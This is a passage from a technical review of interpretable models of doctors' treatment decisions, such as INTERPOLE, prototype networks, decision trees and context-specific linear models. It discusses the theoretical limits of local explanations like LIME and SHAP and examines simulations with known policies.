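The simplified tree shows which findings lead to which action at this visit. In the MRI tree, a patient with a small hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, gets another scan unless the dementia score is already severe. A patient with severe dementia at the first visit gets no scan, because the diagnosis is clear. The full probabilities also show where uncertainty comes from. A patient may be on the border between two paths, or may clearly belong to a leaf where doctors treated similar patients differently.

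The history vector is hard to interpret. In the MRI model it has eight numbers, none with a clinical meaning. This matters less in the simplest version, where each leaf outputs a fixed vector, so the next visit's tree depends only on which leaf the patient reached last time. A tree with ten leaves then has at most eleven versions, one for the first visit and one for each leaf, and someone could print them all. Listing the versions by leaf no longer works when the new vector also depends on the old one. Pace and colleagues used this more complex version for their simulated doctor who treats anyone with a positive test in the last three steps.

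### INTERPOLE

Hüyük and colleagues summarise the history as a set of beliefs about the patient's condition. Their model, INTERPOLE, requires the analyst to list the possible conditions in advance. For the MRI decision these are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. A belief assigns a probability to each one and changes after every visit, as in a hidden Markov model, a standard model for processes that can only be observed indirectly:

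bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Σₛ bₜ(s) · T(s′ | s, aₜ) · O(zₜ | aₜ, s′)

T is the probability the doctor assigns to condition s turning into s′ after action a. O is the probability the doctor assigns to result z for a patient in condition s′. The sign ∝ means that the values still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Neither T nor O has to be medically correct. In one of the simulations, a patient is either healthy or ill throughout, and the doctor initially considers the two equally likely. The test is negative for 60% of healthy patients and 40% of ill ones. After two negative results, the correct probability that the patient is healthy is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. But the simulated doctor believes that only 20% of ill patients test negative, and so calculates the probability as 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90.

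A doctor who stops testing at this point may either require 90% certainty and trust the test too much, or require 69% certainty and judge the test correctly. Other sequences of results can help distinguish the two. After one negative and one positive result, the correct belief is back at 0.5, while the biased doctor's is 0.6. Even so, Hüyük and colleagues had to give the model the initial belief in this simulation, because during training it could trade off the initial belief against the accuracy of the test.

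#### From beliefs to actions

Each action a has a mean vector μₐ, a point in the space of beliefs, and the closest action is the most likely one:

π(a | b) = exp( −η‖b − μₐ‖² ) / Σ_c exp( −η‖b − μ_c‖² )

where c runs over all the actions. The number η controls how sharply the doctor switches between actions. At η = 0 the choice is random, and at very large values the closest action always wins. With two actions, the squares of b cancel out and the log-odds of the first action become

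2η(μ₁ − μ₂) · b − η( ‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖² )

INTERPOLE models the policy as a logistic regression on beliefs instead of measurements. The coefficients are the same for every patient, so the model is a global linear one.

With three conditions, all possible beliefs fit into a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one condition, and a straight line separates the beliefs at which the doctor tends to scan from those at which the doctor tends not to. In an invented example, the mean for scanning is at certain impairment, and the mean for not scanning is halfway between normal and dementia. With η = 1, the log-odds of a scan are 3 × b(impairment) − 1.5. In words, the doctor tends to order an MRI if impairment is more likely than not. When the doctor's belief in impairment is 0.8, the probability of a scan is 0.71.

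In the model fitted to real patients, one person with normal functioning stayed near the boundary and had scans at about half of their visits. Another patient, whom the model placed on the way from impairment to dementia, had a scan at every visit.

A straight line can represent doctors who stop ordering scans once they are sure of dementia, although Pace and colleagues object that INTERPOLE can't. The line in the invented example does this by putting the normal and dementia corners on the same side. But a straight line can't represent a doctor who scans only when torn between normal and dementia. Along the edge between those two corners, the log-odds of a scan must rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat, so they can't peak where the diagnosis is uncertain and a doctor has most reason to order a test.

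A reader can use INTERPOLE to learn how sure doctors need to be before they act, which can make a written guideline more precise. Hüyük and colleagues consider a guideline that recommends a further test if the risk of disease is "significant". In their model, the threshold lies halfway between the two actions' means, so if those means are at risks of 60% and 20%, "significant" means above 40%. A reader can also work out how a different scan result would have changed the doctor's beliefs, and so whether the scan was worth ordering.

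The link from observations to beliefs is harder to follow. No neural network is involved, but with 12 possible observations, three conditions and two actions, O has 72 entries and T has 18. The triangle shows where the patient's point is, but the reader would have to work through these tables visit by visit to see why it moved. One of the clinicians Hüyük and colleagues consulted said it wasn't clear how the points are calculated. The list of conditions is also a strong assumption. The researchers defend it by arguing that doctors already think in these categories, and they don't claim to recover anyone's real intentions.

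### Prototype patients

Doctors also draw on earlier patients who resemble the one in front of them. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that makes predictions through such comparisons. A recurrent network turns each sequence into a list of numbers, which the model compares with a small set of stored examples called prototypes. The similarity is exp(−distance²), which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for very different cases. Training penalises prototypes that are nearly alike and, every few rounds, replaces each prototype with the closest real example.

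The model predicted a negative rating for a restaurant review that praised the pizza but complained about slow service. The review had a similarity of 0.69 to one that described good food and terrible service, which had a weight of 2.1 toward a negative rating, and 0.30 to one about slow service, which had a weight of 1.1. Together, these contribute 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.78.

Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, used the same design for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors choose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The score for treatment i after history h is

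cᵢ + Bᵢ₁s₁(h) + Bᵢ₂s₂(h) + … + Bᵢₙsₙ(h)

where sⱼ(h) is the similarity to prototype j. The usual exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. There are ten prototypes, each a real patient's record up to some point, and only the two most similar count towards any prediction.

Ten patient charts, each with its treatment probabilities, then describe the hospital's policy. One shows a patient who received low doses throughout, and doctors usually give no treatment to patients like that. Another shows a patient whom doctors treated aggressively, probably for severe sepsis. A clinician can judge from the charts whether the treatments make sense.

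The charts don't show why the network represents two patients as similar. It may represent two people with matching heart rates and blood pressures very differently because of a blood test, and a clinician comparing their charts could easily attribute the difference to the wrong feature.

### From describing doctors to advising them

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* turns a readable model of current practice into a new policy. It starts by fitting a decision tree to past treatments, and each leaf of the tree groups patients with similar treatment probabilities. The simplest new policy always gives the most common treatment in the patient's leaf. A looser policy keeps the k most common treatments and rescales their shares to sum to 100%. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and k = 2, it recommends the first treatment with probability 62.5% and the second with probability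 37.5%. Another version picks whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome in that leaf.

Patients with chronic diseases usually stay on the same drug, so an ordinary decision tree tends to split by previous drug and then repeat the same questions on each branch. Using one tree to predict whether the doctor switches drugs and a second to predict the new drug avoids this repetition. Suppose the first tree predicts a 10% chance of a switch, and the second assigns 0.5 to the current drug and 0.3 and 0.2 to two others. The model drops the current drug and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying these by the 10% chance of a switch gives final probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 for the two alternatives, with 0.90 for staying on the current drug.

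Staying close to current practice makes it easier to estimate from old records how well a new policy would work. Importance sampling, a common method, weights each past patient by a product over all visits:

(new policy's probability of the treatment given) / (doctors' probability of that treatment)

If the new policy often disagrees with the doctors, a few patients end up with nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures how many patients' worth of information is left. In the arthritis data, with about 780 test patients, it was 406 for the most-common-treatment policy and between 3 and 7 for four policies from reinforcement learning. Estimated disease activity was about 1.8 points lower under the most-common-treatment policy than under the doctors' decisions. In the sepsis data, the effective sample size for random treatment was 1.6, too small for the estimate of its value to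 be useful. That estimate was 97.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, the highest of any policy, compared with 71.6 for the doctors.

The paper argues that linear models suit this purpose less well because they don't naturally group patients. This hardly matters for the simplest policy, since any model that gives treatment probabilities also gives a most likely treatment, but the outcome-based policy needs groups of patients to average outcomes over. Groups also allow a fairer comparison of treatments. If the tree is deep enough and its variables include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, differences in treatment within a leaf reflect doctors' habits rather than how ill the patients were. If a relevant variable is missing, the outcome-based policy may look better than it is, as the paper acknowledges.

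Groups can also help an analyst spot a misleading estimate. When Matsson and Johansson evaluated a policy of giving sepsis patients no drugs, it appeared to beat the doctors. The prototypes suggested that this was because doctors rarely leave the sickest patients untreated, so those patients contribute almost nothing to the estimate. To make the same check, an analyst with thousands of separate coefficient sets would first have to sort them into groups, for example with the small dictionary of coefficient patterns that Al-Shedivat and colleagues proposed.

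### A patient never seen before

With a decision tree built on hand-made summaries, a reader can work out without a computer what the doctor would do with a new patient, and can even state the rule before the patient arrives. For example, the rule might be that patients who are on antibiotics and have creatinine more than one standard deviation above average get another dose half of the time.

With CPR, nobody can do this after the first day, because the coefficients depend on a record the encoder has yet to process. Deuschel and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the model takes in new information throughout treatment.

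Once computed, the coefficients give a more precise answer than the tree. For the invented patient from the previous section, who was on antibiotics and had a creatinine of 1.5, the probability of another dose was 0.55, and each further standard deviation of creatinine roughly halved the odds. In the tree, a rise in creatinine from 1.5 to 2.5 changes nothing, but a rise from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the patient to a different leaf.

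Neither model gives a clear warning if the new patient is unlike anyone in the data. The tree still assigns the patient to a leaf, and CPR still produces coefficients that look as exact as any others. A prototype model can make the problem visible. If the network places the patient far from all ten prototypes, every similarity is close to zero, and the reader can see that the prediction depends almost entirely on the intercepts.

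None of these models can show how any one doctor decides if the analyst fitted it to the pooled records of many. In a leaf where half of the patients got antibiotics, some doctors may always prescribe them and others never, or each doctor may prescribe them about half the time. A probability of 0.5 from CPR is ambiguous in the same way.

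## Theory: when a locally linear description is exact, approximate or empty

Almost every policy is approximately linear close enough to any one patient. If the log-odds of treatment are a smooth function of temperature, for example, a short enough stretch of the curve looks straight. Suppose the log-odds are x². The tangent at x = 1 is the line 2x − 1, and the gap between the curve and the line is (x − 1)². The line is off by only 0.01 at x = 1.1, but at x = −1 it is off by 4 and rises where the curve falls.

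*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points out that every neural network built from ReLU units is a piecewise linear function, so it is exactly linear within each piece. A network trained on coin tosses instead of a doctor's decisions would still have an exact linear formula around almost every patient. The existence of a local linear description is therefore no evidence about how a doctor decides. The description becomes informative only if it covers a large enough region and there are limits on what its coefficients can depend on.

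### The size of the region

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) defines a local explanation as a simple model for a region around a case, as Fossemò and colleagues do. Its error, the local loss, is the share of cases in the region for which it disagrees with the original model. If the region contains only the case itself, the loss is zero but the explanation is worthless. The paper therefore also measures the local mass, the probability that a new case falls in the region.

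The local mass determines whether an auditor can check the explanation. An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations needs several known cases in the same region to estimate the loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows as the regions shrink, and in data with many measurements the regions are often tiny. If the seven antibiotics measurements were independent and evenly spread, a region covering half the range of each would contain 1 patient in 128, or about 33 of the 4,195. A region covering a fifth of each range would contain 1 in 78,125, so most such regions would be empty.

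Each set of coefficients in CPR applies to a region that covers all possible values of today's measurements but only one history. On day one every patient has the same empty history, so an analyst can check a single formula against thousands of decisions. By day four hardly any two patients have the same history, so there is usually only one decision to check for each set of coefficients. The analyst can then only test the coefficients on groups of similar histories, and the result depends on what counts as similar.

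### Coefficients that depend on the measurements

Suppose the coefficients can depend on the same measurements that they multiply. Let f(x) be the log-odds of treatment under any policy whatsoever, and set

θ(x) = f(x) · x / |x|²

where |x|² is the sum of the squared measurements. Then, for every x other than zero,

θ(x) · x = f(x) · (x · x) / |x|² = f(x)

This "linear model" reproduces the policy exactly, but the derivation assumed nothing about the policy, so the fit is no evidence of anything.

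The coefficients can also mislead. Suppose a doctor's log-odds are 2x₁, so x₂ plays no part, and a patient has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The log-odds are 2 and |x|² is 5, which gives coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8. The measurement the doctor ignores gets twice the weight of the one the doctor uses. Coefficients of −2 and 2 would fit this patient just as well, since −2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 2.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's penalty discourages solutions of this kind, and CPR excludes them by keeping today's measurements out of the encoder. With the history fixed, one set of coefficients must work for every value of x. A policy can fail that requirement, so a good fit is evidence that the doctors' policy meets it.

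### Two findings on the same day

If the history alone sets the coefficients, one of today's findings cannot change the effect of another. Suppose a doctor treats when exactly one of two findings, fever and a high white blood cell count, is present. The rule is invented, but a doctor who orders a third test whenever two others disagree is following the same pattern. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. For a fixed history the log-odds are b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and to get all four cases right the model needs

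b < 0 (neither finding)

b + w₁ > 0 (fever only)

b + w₂ > 0 (high count only)

b + w₁ + w₂ < 0 (both findings)

Adding the two middle lines gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, and adding the first and last gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ < 0. These contradict each other, so no coefficients work. If the four cases are equally common, the best-fitting logistic model has an intercept and coefficients of zero. It predicts 0.5 for everyone and has an AUROC of 0.5, although the doctor's decisions are perfectly predictable. A larger encoder would not help unless today's findings could be inferred from the history.

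A two-level decision tree gets every case right by splitting on fever and then, on both branches, on the white cell count. A logistic regression can also get every case right if it includes the product of the two findings. For example, the log-odds −2 + 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 8x₁x₂ are −2, 2, 2 and −2 in the four cases.

CPR can represent the same rule if one of the findings is from the previous day. If the patient had no fever yesterday, the log-odds are −2 + 4x₂, and if the patient had one, they are 2 − 4x₂. So whether CPR can describe the doctor exactly depends on whether the interacting findings arrive on the same day.

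With two findings, 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules can be written as a weighted sum with a cutoff, including "treat if either is present" and "treat if both are present". With three findings, only 104 of 256 can. Doctors don't choose their rules at random, so these counts don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, but the share of possible rules that can't be written this way grows with the number of findings.

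### Coefficient or intercept

In a context-specific linear model, the intercept can absorb any function of the history. A doctor who always repeats yesterday's decision therefore fits this form with every coefficient on today's measurements equal to zero. An analyst can learn these coefficients only if today's measurements vary in ways the history does not predict.

Suppose temperature hardly changes overnight. One doctor's log-odds of treating are twice today's standardised temperature, and another's are twice yesterday's. In CPR, the first doctor has a temperature coefficient of 2 and an intercept of zero, while the second has a coefficient of zero and an intercept equal to twice yesterday's reading. If the two readings differ by 0.1 standard deviations, the log-odds differ by 0.2, so when one doctor treats with probability 0.50, the other treats with probability 0.55. The doctors make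 almost the same decisions, even though today's temperature matters in only one of the two explanations.

Adding patients improves the estimate only slowly when today's temperature is highly correlated with yesterday's. If the correlation is r, a regression on both can use only a share 1 − r² of the variation in today's temperature to estimate its coefficient. It needs about 1 / (1 − r²) times as many patients to be as precise as it would be if the two temperatures were uncorrelated, which is 5.3 times as many at r = 0.9 and 50 times as many at r = 0.99. An encoder may predict today's temperature even better from the whole history, which would leave less variation to use. If the intercept and the coefficient on today's temperature can explain the decisions almost equally well, a lasso penalty on the coefficients but not on the intercept would favour the intercept, and a reader might then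 conclude that doctors ignore today's temperature.

Deuschel and colleagues criticise POETREE because its hidden state acts only as an additive bias and leaves the weights unchanged. But if measurements barely change from day to day, we can't tell from the records whether the doctors used history in any other way. If today's measurements always equal yesterday's, the encoder effectively has today's measurements and can again use the empty formula θ(x) = f(x) · x / |x|².

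Pooling several doctors causes a different problem, because the pooled policy can be nonlinear even when each doctor's policy is exactly linear in log-odds. Suppose two doctors treat equal numbers of patients and each follows a logistic rule for temperature x, one with log-odds 4(x − 1) and the other with 4(x + 1). At x = 0, 1 and 2, the pooled probabilities of treatment are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.99. The pooled log-odds are 0, 1.1 and 4.7, so they rise by 1.1 over the first unit and by 3.6 over the second. Adding the doctor's identity to the context would solve this, if the records include it.

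### Borrowing from similar histories

Because so few patients share a history, an analyst has to estimate each set of coefficients partly from patients with other histories. As with the bandwidth of a varying-coefficient model, the choice of how similar those histories must be trades bias against variance. Yao and colleagues put this trade-off into a bound on the expected squared error of each coefficient in context c:

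expected squared error ≲ σ² / N_eff(c, δ) + δ^(2α) + λ²

The sign ≲ means the bound leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the error changes rather than how large it is. The first term is variance, where σ² is the noise in the outcomes and N_eff is the effective number of neighbours, meaning cases whose contexts are within distance δ of c. The second term is the bias from treating neighbours as if they had the same coefficients. The exponent α is larger when the true coefficients change more smoothly with context, which makes this bias disappear faster as δ shrinks. The last term is the bias from a penalty of strength λ, which pulls the coefficients of neighbouring contexts together even if the true coefficients differ.

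The review's printed definition of N_eff is a sum of weights that add up to 1, so N_eff would always equal 1. The bound makes sense if N_eff is instead a count, such as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

As an example, suppose the context is a single number between 0 and 1, with 4,000 cases spread evenly over that range, σ² = 1, α = 1 and no penalty.

| Width δ | Cases nearby | Variance | Bias | Sum |
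|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.0250 | 0.0001 | 0.0251 |

The widest neighbourhood blurs real differences, and the narrowest has so few cases that the coefficients are mostly noise.

If the context has d numbers, roughly nδᵈ cases are nearby. Choosing the best δ for each n gives an error proportional to n^(−2α/(2α+d)). When α = 1, halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data if the context is one number, and 8,192 times as much if it is the 24 numbers in a four-day antibiotics history.

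This calculation applies to methods that average over neighbours in the full context. Yao and colleagues note that a shared encoder like CPR's raises the effective sample size. If only yesterday's decision affects the coefficients, and the encoder learns this, the 24 numbers reduce to a single yes-or-no value. The bound doesn't give the effective sample size for a neural network, so the analyst has to assess it by experiment, for example by retraining on different samples of patients and comparing the coefficients.

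#### Spurious adaptation

More data doesn't always help. Yao and colleagues use the term spurious adaptation for a model that adjusts to a feature which predicts well in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose that in one hospital the doctor who gives temperature the most weight happens to work on the ward with the oldest patients. An encoder that receives age but not the doctor's identity will learn that temperature counts for more in old patients. Another million records from the same hospital would make that coefficient more precise without making it more useful in other hospitals.

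Overfitting looks similar to spurious adaptation but has a different cause. An overfitted model fits noise because it has too few cases in each context, so more cases or a stronger penalty will help. In spurious adaptation, the model can fit a strong and stable pattern. According to Yao and colleagues, the remedy is to change the training environment or add an explicit constraint that favours relationships that hold across environments.

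### What LIME returns for a linear model

Post-hoc surrogates also depend on a neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME returns when the black box is itself linear, which ought to be the easiest case. For data in tables, LIME divides each measurement into bins, four by default. For each altered copy of the patient it records only whether each measurement falls into the same bin as the patient's own, and it fits the surrogate to those yes-or-no variables. With many copies, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the coefficients amounts to

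LIME coefficient for xⱼ = aⱼ × ( average of xⱼ inside the patient's bin − average outside it )

where aⱼ is the true coefficient and both averages are weighted by closeness to the patient, with the bandwidth as the width σ in LIME's formula.

One of their test functions was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect. At a bandwidth of 1, the theoretical coefficients were about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the rest. LIME identified the right features, but a reader would think the first mattered nearly three times as much as the second. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation because its averages inside and outside the bin were equal. The surrogate's prediction for the patient was also generally wrong, even with many copies.

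*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to any black-box function. Drawing enough copies removes the random variation between runs, but the fixed value that the explanation settles on still depends on the bandwidth and the number of bins. Changing the bandwidth can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. In an experiment from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

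These results apply only to post-hoc surrogates, since a model that is linear by construction involves no bins or bandwidth.

### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much information a local explanation adds to the prediction. Knowing the prediction for one patient rules out every function that gives that patient a different prediction. The researchers call an explanation informative if it narrows the remaining functions to a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

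If we know that the model is linear, its prediction and its slopes at one point determine the whole function. The slopes become uninformative if we know only that the model stays within a small distance of a linear function. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Slopes are informative if the function has small enough slopes and curvature, or if the provider of the explanation guarantees that it holds over a region around the point. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, which is uninformative on decision trees in general but informative on shallow ones.

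Their theorems concern post-hoc explanations, but the same reasoning helps with CPR. The coefficients and intercept determine every prediction for one history, but not the predictions for a slightly different history unless the encoder's output is known to change slowly as the history changes, which CPR's training loss does not require.

#### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the shares a method assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

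Suppose a user has to decide from such an attribution whether raising a patient's temperature would raise or lower the prediction. Call the rate of correct answers the sensitivity when the prediction would fall and the specificity when it would rise, each taken for the least favourable model. If the class of possible models is rich enough, which moderately large neural networks easily satisfy, the theorem states that

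sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, at 0.5 for each.

With a single feature, the feature's share is f(x) minus the average of f over some reference population. Changing f far from this patient can give that average any value without affecting f nearby, so any share is compatible with any local behaviour.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain slopes and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that this kind of failure can occur even with simple functions. It proves that attributions to single features cannot represent some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups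 of features can.

The rule "treat if exactly one finding is present" shows the difficulty with single features. If the two findings are fever and a high white cell count, and their four combinations are equally common, SHAP gives a patient with a fever and a normal count a share of 0.25 for each finding. The two shares correctly add up to 0.5, the difference between this patient's treatment probability of 1 and the average of 0.5. But a reader can't tell from them that a high count would reverse the decision.

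The impossibility theorem does not apply to models that are linear by construction. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all of the methods they tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and CPR's log-odds are linear in today's measurements. Past measurements enter CPR through the encoder, so exact recovery is not assured for their SHAP shares. To learn how a higher temperature two days ago would have changed today's prediction, an analyst can change the reading and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can answer such questions reliably, although the number of runs can be large. In one example with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect at least 90% of the cases in which the features matter, with no false alarms.

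### The cost of computing an explanation

Local explanations are not always easier to find than global ones. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines an explanation as the smallest set of features that settles the decision. For a local explanation, fixing these features at one patient's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. For a global explanation, a single set of features must do this for every patient.

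Suppose a doctor treats anyone with at least three of five findings. For a patient with all five, any three are enough, so there are ten equally short local explanations. The global explanation is the full set of five. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is only ever one smallest global set, while the number of smallest local sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. This partly explains their results on how hard the smallest set is to find:

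| Model | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | hard (coNP-complete) |
| Decision tree | hard (NP-complete) | fast |
| ReLU network | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | hard (coNP-complete) |

A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. The hard problems have no fast method unless P = NP, which most researchers consider false.

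In a linear model, the local problem is fast to solve because the weights give each finding's contribution directly. An algorithm can add the largest contributions one by one until the remaining findings could no longer reverse the decision. The global problem includes questions such as whether potassium ever matters, which depends on whether some combination of the other findings falls just short of the cutoff. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature. But a computer can check all 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no findings almost instantly, so the theorem makes no practical difference for a model as small as a single antibiotics regression.

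These results apply to models that are linear by construction. CPR is a linear model once its history is fixed, so this kind of explanation can be computed quickly for a single decision. A search for the measurements that matter under any history would have to include the encoder, which makes the problem more like the one for networks. But the theorems only cover the time needed to compute one kind of explanation. A set of measurements that takes a long time to find may still be easy for a person to read.

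### Testable conditions for sufficiency

Together, these results suggest when context-specific linear models are enough to describe how people decide. An analyst can check each of the following conditions, preferably on cases not used in training.

1. For a given history, today's measurements do not change each other's effects, and each has a straight-line effect on the log-odds. Adding their squares and products should not improve predictions, and neither should a black-box model that receives the history and today's measurements together.
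2. The history changes the coefficients as well as the intercept. A model with one fixed set of coefficients and a history-dependent intercept should predict worse. If it predicts equally well, the simpler model is enough.
3. Today's measurements contain new information. A model that predicts them from the history should leave a substantial part of their variation unexplained.
4. There are enough similar histories. Retraining on different samples of patients should give nearly the same coefficients for the same history.
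5. The coefficients change slowly. A difference in the past record that clinicians consider irrelevant should hardly affect them.
6. The coefficients also hold in other hospitals and in later years, or the analyst limits the conclusions to the hospital and period in the data.
7. The records do not mix doctors with very different habits. Where they identify the doctor, adding that identity to the context should leave the coefficients much the same.
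8. The reader needs an explanation of individual decisions. For a general account of what the hospital does, a short list of coefficient patterns or a small tree would also have to reproduce the local models with little loss of accuracy.

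## Simulations in which the true policy is known

In a simulation, the researcher writes the policy and generates the decisions from it, so they can check the fitted model's coefficients directly against the true policy. Hospital records don't allow this check because they don't contain the true policy.

### CPR's main simulation

Deuschel and colleagues simulated a decision-maker whose response to today's measurement depends on an earlier measurement and an earlier action:

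log-odds of acting = θₜxₜ + decision noise

θₜ = xₜ₋τ(2aₜ₋τ − 1) + t/T + policy noise

Here τ is the lag and T is the length of the sequence. The factor 2a − 1 is +1 if the decision-maker acted τ steps ago and −1 if not. Suppose the lag is 4, the measurement four steps ago was 1.5, and today is step 9 of 15. Without noise, the coefficient is 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 if the decision-maker acted then, and −1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9 if not. If today's measurement is 1, the probability of acting is 0.89 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

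The default simulation had 200 sequences of 15 steps, a lag of 4 and no noise, with a new measurement between −2 and 2 at every step. The researchers held out 15% of the sequences for testing, which left 170 sequences, or 2,550 decisions. They varied five settings one at a time: the number of training sequences, their length, the lag, the decision noise and the policy noise. They repeated each setting on three independently simulated datasets.

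Deuschel and colleagues compared CPR with a recurrent neural network that predicts the action directly. The network has no coefficient for today's measurement, so they used the gradient, which is the slope of the network's output as that measurement changes. This is a post-hoc local explanation, similar to LIME with a very small neighbourhood.

They scored both models by how closely the estimated action probabilities and the estimated coefficients each correlated with the true values. They report that CPR did better than the network on both measures and that its estimates converged to the true values. The paper plots the correlations as curves but does not give the numbers in the text, and it draws no separate conclusions about the amount of data, the lag or the noise.

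Some of these settings are harder for any method. The decision-maker can look back to an earlier measurement at 11 of the 15 steps when the lag is 4, but at only 5 when the lag is 10. A longer lag leaves fewer useful decisions to learn from and requires the encoder to retain each measurement for longer. Policy noise changes the true coefficient in a way that no method can predict from the history. If the noise has the same variance as the predictable part of the coefficient, even the best possible estimate has a correlation of only 0.71 with the true coefficient.

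A high correlation can also hide errors that would matter to a reader. If every estimated coefficient were 1 more than half the true coefficient, the correlation would be perfect, but a true coefficient of −1 would be estimated as +0.5. The reader would then think that a high measurement makes action more likely when it makes action less likely.

### Built-in coefficients and gradients

The comparison with gradients depends on whether the researchers differentiated the network's log-odds or its probability, which the paper's formula does not specify. In a perfectly trained network, the gradient of the log-odds equals the true coefficient, but the gradient of the probability shrinks as the probability nears 0 or 1, as LIME's coefficients do. With true coefficients spread evenly between −2 and 2, this shrinkage alone would limit a perfect network to a correlation of about 0.90.

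The network also predicted the action probabilities less accurately than CPR did. Its gradients may therefore have been worse because it had learned the policy less well, rather than because gradients are a poor way to interpret a network. A researcher could separate these explanations by training the network on more data until it predicted as well as CPR, then comparing the coefficients again. The gradients might still be worse, since accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes.

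The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that, when the true policy is linear for each history and there are only a few thousand decisions, a model with that form built in learns the policy better than a network that has to learn the form from the data.

### Two smaller simulations

In a second simulation, Deuschel and colleagues generated 2,000 sequences of nine steps, with measurements between −1 and 1. The coefficient on the current measurement was four times the previous measurement, so it ranged from −4 to 4. The intercept was (t − 5)/4, which rose from −1 at the first step to 1 at the ninth. CPR recovered both, with a slight bias at the high and low ends.

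The researchers plotted the estimates against the true values, which is in one way a stricter test than a correlation because it would show errors of size or sign. The paper doesn't explain the bias, but one possible cause is the lasso penalty. When coefficients are large, many probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, so shrinking the coefficients a little barely changes the predictions.

The third simulation used a strict threshold, with measurements between 0 and 1. The decision-maker acted when today's measurement was below 0.5 if the previous one was also below 0.5, and when today's was 0.5 or more if the previous one was too. CPR's probabilities closely followed this rule but can't match it perfectly, because a logistic curve changes gradually around the threshold. For example, with an intercept of 10 and a coefficient of −20, the probability of acting is 0.98 at a measurement of 0.3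 but only 0.73 at 0.45, where the true probability is 1.

The reversing threshold is also easy to write as a decision tree, with one question about the previous measurement and one about today's. CPR can represent it only because the two measurements come from different days.

### The same policies as single equations

Deuschel and colleagues present the second simulation as a case where simple decision models combine into a policy too complex for a single model that ignores time and context. But a single model that includes time and context can be very short. The policy in the second simulation is

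log-odds = 4xₜ₋₁xₜ + (t − 5)/4

and the main one, with its default settings, is

log-odds = xₜ₋₄(2aₜ₋₄ − 1)xₜ + (t/T)xₜ

An analyst who knew which earlier step mattered could fit either equation by ordinary logistic regression. Without that knowledge, the analyst could include a product for every earlier step and use a lasso penalty to remove the ones that don't help. CPR's advantage is that it can find the pattern without anyone listing the candidates. Once an analyst has found the pattern, the single equation explains the policy better than thousands of sets of coefficients. The simulations compare CPR only with a recurrent network, so they can't show whether local models were needed.

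The simulations also avoid several difficulties of medical records. Each measurement is independent of all earlier ones, so its effect can't be confused with theirs, as the effect of today's temperature could be with that of yesterday's. Actions don't affect later measurements, whereas antibiotics can bring down a fever. Each step has only one measurement, so the effect of one measurement can never depend on another from the same step. Deuschel and colleagues acknowledge that the true policy for a given history may be nonlinear, but they don't simulate one that a logistic model would approximate badly.

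### POETREE's simulated doctor

Pace and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients over nine steps. At the start, 80% of the patients are ill, and treating an ill patient works 40% of the time. The doctor sees a diagnostic test and ten irrelevant measurements, and treats anyone who has tested positive at any of the last three steps, including the current one.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
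| POETREE | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Recurrent network | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The standard errors were all below 0.04, so the difference between POETREE and the recurrent network may be due to chance, but INTERPOLE was clearly worse.

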